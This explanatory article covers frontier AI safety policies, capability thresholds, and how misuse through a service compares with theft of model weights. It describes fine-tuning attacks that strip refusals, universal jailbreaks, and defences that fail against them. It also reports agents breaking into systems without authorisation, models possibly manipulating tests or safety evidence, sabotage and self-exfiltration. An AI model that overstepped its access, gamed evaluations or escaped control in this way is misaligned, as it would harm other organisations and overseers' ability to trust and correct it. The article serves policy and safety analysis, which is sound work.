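# Capability thresholds for training and releasing frontier AI, and the risk of stolen model weights

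## Frontier safety policies and the rule they share

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for its own frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. It ties the training and release of new models to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The best known are the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude; the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Developers wrote these policies to guard against customers misusing a model through the developer's service and thieves copying the model and running it with no restrictions.

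### How a model is made, and who holds it

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them. The program reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program is not much of a secret, and nearly all of the difference between a strong model and a weak one is in the weights.

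Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The weights start out random. A training program takes a passage of text from the internet, a book or computer code, compares the model's prediction for the next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, and the weights hold a great deal of information about chemistry, programming and other subjects people write about. But the model is still a poor assistant, and it will continue a dangerous question as readily as a recipe.

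Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller amount of data, such as several thousand sample conversations in which an assistant answers well and declines to help with weapons. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods change the same weights that pretraining set. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in those weights like everything else it learned, and anyone who has a copy can keep training them.

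Model weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model takes a rack of expensive chips, but far fewer than training it did.

Most customers never have access to a model's weights. They use a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. The model runs in a data centre, and only its answers are sent back. Because everything passes through the developer's service, the developer can screen requests and answers, keep records, close an account or quickly replace the model. It can do none of this with a copy that somebody else is running. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives up this control on the day of release.

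### An if-then rule in four parts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states the rule briefly. In that version, which Anthropic has since replaced, the company promised not to train or release a model able to do catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before continuing.

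The commitment has four parts: a capability threshold that describes a dangerous ability in advance, a test of whether a particular model has that ability, a set of safeguards for each threshold, and a decision after testing about whether to proceed, wait or stop.

Much of the rule's appeal is that the developer sets the threshold and the safeguards before any model has the relevant ability, and so before a launch date depends on the decision. People can also agree on the rule without agreeing on forecasts. A developer who thinks dangerous models are ten years away and one who expects them next spring can accept the same commitment, since it requires fairly little until a test comes back positive.

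*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's version of this rule in three steps. Researchers identify the ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability it would need to play a part in each. Testers then run "early warning evaluations" often enough to warn them before a model reaches that level. When a model sets off the warning, the company decides what to do under a mitigation plan, which should take account of the balance of benefits and risks.

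The same rule can govern both further training and release. Restricting training makes sense because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, before any customer could misuse the model. Anthropic's first policy required containment measures, which mostly protect the weights, to be ready before the company trained a model past a threshold, and deployment measures to be ready before anyone used it.

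Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have suitable security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A developer's own staff use a new model between training and release, a stage that neither term describes well. Anthropic counted this internal use as deployment from the start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage. The paper pairs research with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that contain the model, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protections against misuse at scale.

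Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that can break into the control systems of an ordinary town waterworks without human guidance. Engineers build twenty mock waterworks networks for testing, and the developer puts the alarm at five break-ins. That is well short of reliable success because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. The threshold comes with two safeguards. The weights must sit on closed-off servers from which nobody can copy anything without the approval of two colleagues. The public service must have a filter that blocks help with attacks on industrial equipment, and a team of hired hackers must have spent a month trying and failing to get round it.

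Halfway through training, the model breaks into one network of the twenty, and training goes on. Two months later it breaks into seven. Training may continue because the closed-off servers are ready, but release has to wait because the hackers beat the filter on the fourth day. Engineers spend six weeks rebuilding the filter, the hackers try for another month and fail, and the model goes on sale. If the servers had not been ready, the developer would have had to stop training and lock down the weights it already had, since each further week of training would have made the loss of a copy more serious.

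Real cases are messier, but even here someone simply chose the figure of five out of twenty. The company that set the threshold also ran the test, judged the filter and stood to make money from the sale.

### Origin and spread

The idea emerged in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling", where "scaling" means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods. It came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and from ARC Evals, the team there that tested models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals later became a separate organisation, METR.

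Anthropic (2023) issued the first policy, effective 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions when they handle more dangerous organisms. A chess program or a language model from 2018 belonged at ASL-1 and needed no precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but were too unreliable, or added too little to what a search engine offers, to raise the risk much. ASL-3 was for models that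 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. Strictly, an ASL is a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model, although Anthropic uses "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that calls for ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged a weak point in the analogy. Laboratories can study the pathogens at the top of the biosafety scale, but nobody had yet built the models for which the upper ASLs were meant. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 blank and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 and each later level before first training a model at the level below, an approach it described as "building the airplane while flying it".

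Anthropic's hardest promise in the policy was to stop scaling, or delay releases, whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint, perhaps within a year or two.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a first Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024 and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The first set covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Dragan and colleagues considered these risks beyond the capabilities of models at the time, and the company planned to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

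Only a handful of companies had such policies before the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish them. METR's review of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reports four more signatories since then and lists twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

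Not all twelve companies had adopted the whole rule. METR found some kind of deployment safeguard in every policy, measures to secure the weights in eleven, and capability thresholds in nine; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no thresholds. Nine policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Six companies had thresholds and conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting a release, but no conditions for halting development. So the "shared" rule is better described as a pattern that the leading developers set and others copied in part.

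### The policies in force

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, is the ninth in under three years, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has largely dropped the earlier system of safety levels and instead pairs each "capability or usage threshold" with two columns of safeguards. The first column lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the second lists what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone.

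Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and is being rewritten. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that the document, most of which goes back to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the old version. *Path to Astra* rates the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had put any model at that level. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices line up with Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Microsoft uses the same name, Frontier Governance Framework, for its actual frontier safety policy.

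Google DeepMind's policy is now at version 3.1. The company's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025; updated April 2026) introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which some domains now have alongside CCLs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level.

The entries below for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI follow METR's December 2025 review, and any of the four companies may have revised its policy since.

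| Developer | Policy | Version and date | Name for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, Tracked Capability Levels |
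| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 | Capability thresholds, with low, medium, high and critical risk levels |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Critical Capability Thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 | Quantitative thresholds, with no special name |

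METR's list has companies from South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42) and Canada (Cohere), but none from China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading developers. Mistral, the best-known French developer, is also missing.

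## How risk from malicious users differs from risk from stolen weights

A person who wants dangerous help from a closed model can try to get it through the developer's service, or obtain the weights and run the model elsewhere. Anthropic built its 2023 policy around this difference and called the two dangers deployment risks and containment risks.

### Use and possession

Deployment risks come from the active use of a model. Anthropic considered harmful requests both from customers using the API and from its own staff, who may be malicious or may have lost control of their accounts to someone who is. Containment risks come from merely possessing a powerful model. Anthropic's examples were a thief using the weights to help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping while the company is using it internally. An engineer who asks the in-house chatbot for help with a nerve agent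 therefore poses a deployment risk, while one who copies the weights onto a drive and walks out poses a containment risk.

The distinction explains why Anthropic wanted containment measures ready before it trained or stored a dangerous model, but deployment measures only before anyone used it. Refusals, filters and account checks have no effect until somebody sends the model a request. Anthropic said in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, that once the stronger security was in place, training could go on whether or not the stronger deployment safeguards were ready.

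The remedies also differ when safeguards are not ready in time. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not protect a released model against misuse, even with a stopgap, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one. If it could not protect the weights, it would delete them. Switching off the public service would not remove the risk of theft, which lasts as long as a copy of the weights exists.

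Anthropic also tested for the two risks differently. To decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic asked in 2023 what the model could do after extra work costing up to 1% as much as its original training. This test ignored the model's refusals because Anthropic assumed that a thief could almost certainly train them away within that budget. To decide whether the model was fit for release, Anthropic would have experts attack the whole service with its refusals and filters switched on. The developer may still sell access to a model that has a dangerous ability if the service passes this second test.

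Publishing a model's weights removes the difference between these two risks, because anyone who downloads them has the same access as a thief. Anthropic noted that a model with dangerous abilities might never pass the release test if its weights were public, or if customers could fine-tune it through the API without anyone checking their data.

A threshold can also require one kind of protection without the other. In version 2.2, Anthropic required both stronger deployment safeguards and stronger security for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher, it required the stronger security and a written case that the model's own goals posed little risk, but not the stronger safeguards against misuse by customers.

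By then Anthropic had replaced "containment measures" with "Security Standard", which it defined as protection against malicious people who steal or tamper with a model. A model that escapes by itself does not fit that definition well. Developers now also use "containment" to mean keeping a running model inside a sandbox during training and tests. This limits what the model can access and is separate from securing its weights against unauthorized people. OpenAI also writes of detecting and containing a model's "misaligned actions", by which it means stopping them before they do damage.

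### The two routes side by side

| | Misuse through the service | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | Anyone with an account, including amateurs; staff with access to internal tools | Criminal hackers, corporate spies, insiders, state agencies |
| What they need | A jailbreak that keeps working over many requests | A way into the systems that hold the weights, then the chips and skill to run the model |
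| Which safeguards still work | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account closures | None that the developer controls; refusals remain only until someone trains them away |
| Whether the developer can see the misuse | Often, though sometimes only afterwards | No |
| Whether the developer can withdraw access | Yes | No |
| How many people gain access | Everyone who learns the jailbreak | A few at first; anyone at all if the thief publishes the weights |
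| How long the danger lasts | Until the developer finds and fixes the jailbreak | For as long as a copy survives and its abilities remain rare |

A malicious user needs a lasting jailbreak because someone trying to develop a weapon needs help at many points. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes involved as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. In a companion report on its deployment safeguards, Anthropic expected such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or even months, so a single answer would not help much.

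Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's refusals and the filters around it. It said in its launch announcement that the new safeguards were not meant to stop other jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the formula for sarin.

A long project also gives the developer more time and more requests in which to notice misuse. Anthropic runs slower, more thorough checks on past conversations, pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and has contractors watch public forums and black markets for them. It aims to strengthen its filters against a new jailbreak within days to weeks. Its testers also found that universal jailbreaks take experts considerable effort to discover and that some make the model noticeably worse at the task. A thief would face none of these obstacles. Anthropic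 writes in its report that stolen weights would give "persistent and unfettered access", which a long weapons project requires.

Theft is much harder to carry out, though. The thief has to break into a guarded network, move a very large file out of it and then run the model on suitable hardware. The amateurs in Anthropic's weapons scenario could hardly do this themselves. They would get the weights only if a more skilled thief shared them, so the danger from theft depends heavily on what the thief does with the weights.

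### A worked example in actor-years

The following example and all its figures are invented. It compares the two routes in actor-years, where one actor-year is one year of unrestricted use of the model by one malicious person or group.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the service over the model's lifetime. The safeguards stop all but 2% of them, and those who succeed keep their access for a tenth of a year, about five weeks, before the developer cuts them off. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights. If that happens, five groups end up with a copy, and each copy stays dangerous for five years.

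Misuse of the service: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 actor-years

Theft of the weights: 0.05 × 5 × 5 = 1.25 actor-years

On these figures, misuse is a slightly bigger problem than theft. But if the thief publishes the weights and 1,000 malicious actors use them, the expected total for theft becomes 0.05 × 1,000 × 5 = 250 actor-years, or 125 times the figure for misuse. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

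| Assumption changed | Misuse (actor-years) | Theft (actor-years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.25 |
| The thief publishes the weights and 1,000 actors use them | 2 | 250 |
| A universal jailbreak spreads to all 1,000 users | 100 | 1.25 |
| The developer takes a year to cut users off | 20 | 1.25 |
| The chance of theft is 10% | 2 | 2.5 |
| The stolen model stays dangerous for only one year | 2 | 0.25 |

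The number of people who end up with access matters more than anything else in the table. For misuse, this number depends on whether a universal jailbreak spreads before the developer fixes it, and for theft, on whether the stolen copy stays with the thief. Halving the chance of theft halves the total risk from theft, but no plausible change in that chance has as large an effect as publication of the stolen weights.

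Publication does not have to be likely for it to dominate. Let q be the chance that a successful thief publishes. The expected total for theft is then

0.05 × [(1 − q) × 25 + q × 5,000] = 1.25 + 248.75q.

On the original figures, theft equals the 2 actor-years from misuse when q is about 0.003, meaning that about one successful thief in 330 would publish the weights. If one in ten would, theft comes to about 26 actor-years.

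An actor-year is a crude unit. The two actor-years of misuse come from twenty people with about five weeks of access each, and if a weapons project takes months, most of them lose access before they finish. One group with a stolen copy and two uninterrupted years could get much further. The unit also counts an amateur the same as a state laboratory. Finally, an average obscures that misuse, on these figures, is small and steady, while theft most likely never happens but would produce 25 actor-years at once if it did, or 5,000 if the weights were published.

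The last row of the table depends on what other developers release. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the stolen copy adds little risk, so the five years in the example are a guess about how long the model's dangerous abilities will stay rare.

### Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft

In May 2025, the month it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves those safeguards had to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covers anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

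The company gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. Its main weapons scenario involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they do not change the level of risk much. The threshold for AI research raised a different concern, that a model might carry out sabotage inside the company, which could happen without any theft.

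The arithmetic above supports Anthropic's argument for the case it had in mind. A jailbreak that reaches 1,000 people gives 100 actor-years even if the developer fixes it in five weeks, compared with 1.25 for a thief who shares the model with four other groups. The people in Anthropic's scenario, who have an undergraduate degree and bad intentions, are also far more likely to copy a jailbreak from a forum than to recruit an Anthropic engineer.

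But the argument works only if just a few people ever get the stolen weights. It also compares total risks, which is the wrong comparison. Jailbreaks may well be the greater danger overall, but the revision depended on how much extra risk comes from leaving those insiders unguarded. If doing so raises the chance of theft in the example from 5% to 6%, it adds a quarter of an actor-year when the thief keeps the weights and 50 when the thief publishes them. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which figure is closer, because the company published no estimate of the added chance of theft or the chance of onward release.

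The revision is in some tension with the ASL-3 report of the same month. In the report, Anthropic justified its security measures on the grounds that stolen weights would allow the long harmful exchanges central to its weapons scenario. In the revision, it used the same scenario to play down theft. The two statements are compatible, because theft gives far more access than a jailbreak but to fewer people. Which is worse depends on how long a weapons project takes and how many people attempt one, and Anthropic listed both among the uncertainties it was still assessing.

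Theft is also irreversible. A developer that underestimates jailbreaks can improve its filters the next month, but it cannot get stolen weights back. The stolen model may become more dangerous with time, as people find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to tools. Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic told its testers to leave some headroom in case someone stole a model and improved it in the following months.

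The ASL-3 standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that a model at this level should not add much to what such a programme can already do. That is reasonable if the state wants the model for weapons. But even a state that does not need the model's help with weapons might steal it for its commercial value or to speed up its own AI research, and the copy could then leak from a laboratory with weaker security.

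Excluding insiders can also weaken the defence against outsiders. ASL-3 security must still stop criminal hackers, and the first route of attack in Anthropic's report is through employees' laptops and phones. A hacker who takes over the account of an engineer with access to the weights can do much of what the engineer could. Despite the formal exclusion, Anthropic did add controls that help protect these accounts, including a rule that a second person must approve each request for access.

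Anthropic's claim that there are few possible thieves led to a public dispute. Habryka (2025), who runs the internet forum LessWrong, noted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that, with an executive's approval, a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to stop such teams, so Habryka concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

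Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of the company's cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, replied that the May revision had already put this threat out of scope, because people at a cloud provider with access to the relevant systems count as insiders. Habryka objected that almost nobody would read the word that way, and estimated that this reading included 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy refers to access to the systems that process the weights, which is a looser condition. They did not settle the question, which matters for the revision because "relatively few employees" is less reassuring if the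 excluded group runs into the thousands and many of them work for other companies.

Karnofsky also defended the policy itself, writing that the main concern with models of this capability was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that stopping them required the kind of security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers. Karnofsky accepted that this could change with more capable models. This is a fair answer to the worry about corporate spies, who have no obvious reason to give Claude to terrorists, but a weaker answer to the worry that a thief might release the weights to others who would use them to do harm.

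In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the 2026 rewrite of the policy, Karnofsky (2026) recalled that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some believed that it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Karnofsky still regarded weight security as extremely important, but doubted that it was the best part of security to put first, and worried that the emphasis on it had drawn effort away from ordinary improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to protect against state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause in AI development or a comparable slowdown.

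Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4) keeps the 2025 reasoning for the lowest weapons threshold but drops it for the higher ones. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that all developers make a strong argument covering both misuse of their products and theft of their weights. For theft, this will probably require only precautions against opportunistic thieves. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the argument must also hold against well-funded teams, which would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels. For models that could automate AI research, it must hold against top-tier states and against insiders, including the chief executive.

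### When the model itself acts

Harm can also occur without a malicious user or a thief. OpenAI identified two pathways to severe harm that the safeguards for Astra, its Critical-rated model, had to cover: malicious people using the model to attack well-protected systems, and the model taking actions that nobody had authorised.

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, can break into a computer system during an ordinary task without being asked to. For example, an agent with network access may find that breaking into a neighbouring system is easier than solving a difficult problem as set, and do so. Filters that look for malicious requests would not catch this, because the request was innocent.

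The second pathway requires only a capable model that is running and has tools. This is normal during reinforcement learning, and it is also true when testers examine the model, when staff use it for their own work, and when customers give it long assignments after release. OpenAI therefore applies this pathway to both internal development and external deployment. A developer would still face the danger even if it guarded the weights perfectly and never released the model.

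OpenAI measured the tendency with a test based on an incident in which its agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gave models extremely hard tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, so this danger depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on its abilities. Capability thresholds measure only the abilities. Such results are hard to interpret, however, because models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them, as Anthropic warns.

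The safeguards look similar before and after release. During development, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated the training systems, added network controls and expanded its monitoring. It runs a similar monitor for customers, which checks the model's reasoning and actions and can interrupt them. After an interruption, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before the model continues, while in the API the task stops.

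In its original scheme, Anthropic classed a model's escape as a containment risk, but thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the outside world or to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. Anthropic also addressed escape in its deployment measures, promising to keep records of internal use for at least 30 days and to watch them for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world.

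If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, the result would resemble a theft, and some of the same barriers would help prevent it. They would not stop a model that stays where it is and sabotages the work it has been given, a danger for which version 3.4 of the policy has a separate threshold. Anthropic considers this danger most immediate inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety. At first a developer may be able to argue that its models are not capable of serious sabotage. As the models improve, the developer will probably need to restrict and monitor what they do internally and show that they are not inclined to deceive people. Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer must allow for the possibility that they have manipulated the evidence.

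## What a thief can do with the weights by fine-tuning

The filters that screen a model's requests and answers are separate programs, so a thief with the weights can run the model without them, even after copying the filters too. *Public Safety*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, lists content filters, blocklists and prompt shields among the protections that people with direct access to the weights can remove.

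Refusals come with the weights because the developer trained them in. But training that makes "I can't help with that" the most likely reply to a question about nerve agents leaves most of what the model learned about chemistry intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that further fine-tuning on a suitable task quickly revives the hidden ones.

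### Removing refusals and adding ability

A thief might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing, or to teach it something it cannot yet do. Removing refusals is easy, since a small set of examples in which the assistant complies is usually enough. Adding an ability is harder, because a task like breaking into a well-defended network takes knowledge and practice that a model would normally get from its original training.

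Attackers who fine-tune a model mostly do what takes the least effort. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that malicious fine-tuning often removes refusals without adding any harmful ability, because pretrained models already contain a great deal of harmful knowledge.

A model's refusals can hide that knowledge from a test. On a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, human experts score roughly 20%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero as released, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts, so the original zero did not measure what a thief could get out of the model.

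Yang and colleagues, who called their attack *Shadow Alignment*, Lermen and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues published the first attacks of this kind in 2023. They found that a few harmful examples could be enough to suppress refusals, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues also removed the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues showed that an attacker could disguise the training data to get it past the developer's checks.

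*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, May 2026) describes software tools that now automate this attack, removing the protections from open-weight models. The altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware.

### The 1% rule

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic already assumed that such attacks would work, so it judged a model by what it could do either as it stood or after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This work could include fine-tuning, better prompts, access to tools, and scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a long task. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards if the model, with or without this work, could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep going without human help. Anthropic defined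 those early signs as 50% success on a list of test tasks.

The rule also applied to a model at any stage of training, including after pretraining but before it had learned to refuse requests, because a thief could steal a copy made at that stage. Refusals therefore did not affect the classification.

If a model costs $100 million to train, the 1% is $1 million. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, that is enough for about 333,000 chip-hours, or a thousand chips for two weeks. The heaviest fine-tuning attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, on much smaller models of their own, took about 17 hours on two chips. That would cost about $100 at the same price, so $1 million would cover nearly 10,000 such attacks. Removing refusals therefore uses very little of the 1%, which leaves almost all of it for adding ability.

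The rule set the thief's budget at 1% of the training cost, which is $1 million for a model that cost $100 million and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. A real thief's budget doesn't depend on the training cost. The rule also relied on the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time of the test. A thief can keep the weights and apply methods invented later, and Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread by itself after such improvements.

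### How much ability OpenAI could add to gpt-oss

The most detailed public test of what a large budget can buy is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers attacked gpt-oss before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, strong engineering skills and the ability to collect specialised data, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. That budget is about what the 1% rule allows for a $100 million model, or somewhat more. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which few real attackers could match.

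A further round of training easily removed the refusals. Afterwards, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and did as well as before on difficult science questions.

The researchers then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology, with specialist training data and a web browser. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

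The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. On mock computer networks, all the models failed completely without hints. Several other ways of improving the results added at most four percentage points.

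Wallace and colleagues thought that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that kind of work.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this attack had not raised the model to High in either field. This is good evidence that ability is hard to add, but the test had gaps. The training data was fairly small and included no newly discovered software flaws, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to put back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. OpenAI also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight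 models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.

The result also depends on how capable the model already is. gpt-oss was well below the High threshold in cybersecurity, so an attacker had to close the whole gap by fine-tuning. Someone who stole a model already above the threshold would not need to add any capability. OpenAI has since rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, so a thief with Astra's weights would only need to remove its refusals, which is the easier part of the work.

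Other developers have published little of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported results from malicious fine-tuning before its release.

### Refusals that resist further training

Several research groups have tried to build refusals that a thief cannot easily train away. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer is training the model and adjusts the weights until those attacks stop working. Another, SEAM, ties harmful and harmless abilities together, so that training the model to be more harmful also makes it worse at everything else.

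Inventors of such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of text. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attribute this discrepancy partly to each group choosing its own attacks and measures. They therefore ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model.

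An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack could count as successful even if the resulting model had lost its knowledge and could only agree to requests. When the researchers removed the condition, one model's accuracy dropped from 59% to 18%.

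Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered one model's worst score by 0.12, but that model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended version.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for that attack, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned defences still left scores of 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might help when a customer accidentally weakens a model's refusals, but a thief has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

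Most of these models are much smaller than frontier models. In a few early tests on larger ones, 64 harmful examples brought a model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and one with 70 billion to 0.93, so size gave no protection in that range.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that take little compute and no training on models protected by TAR and SEAM, and raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They attribute this to the harmful knowledge that the defences leave in the weights.

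### Leaving the knowledge out

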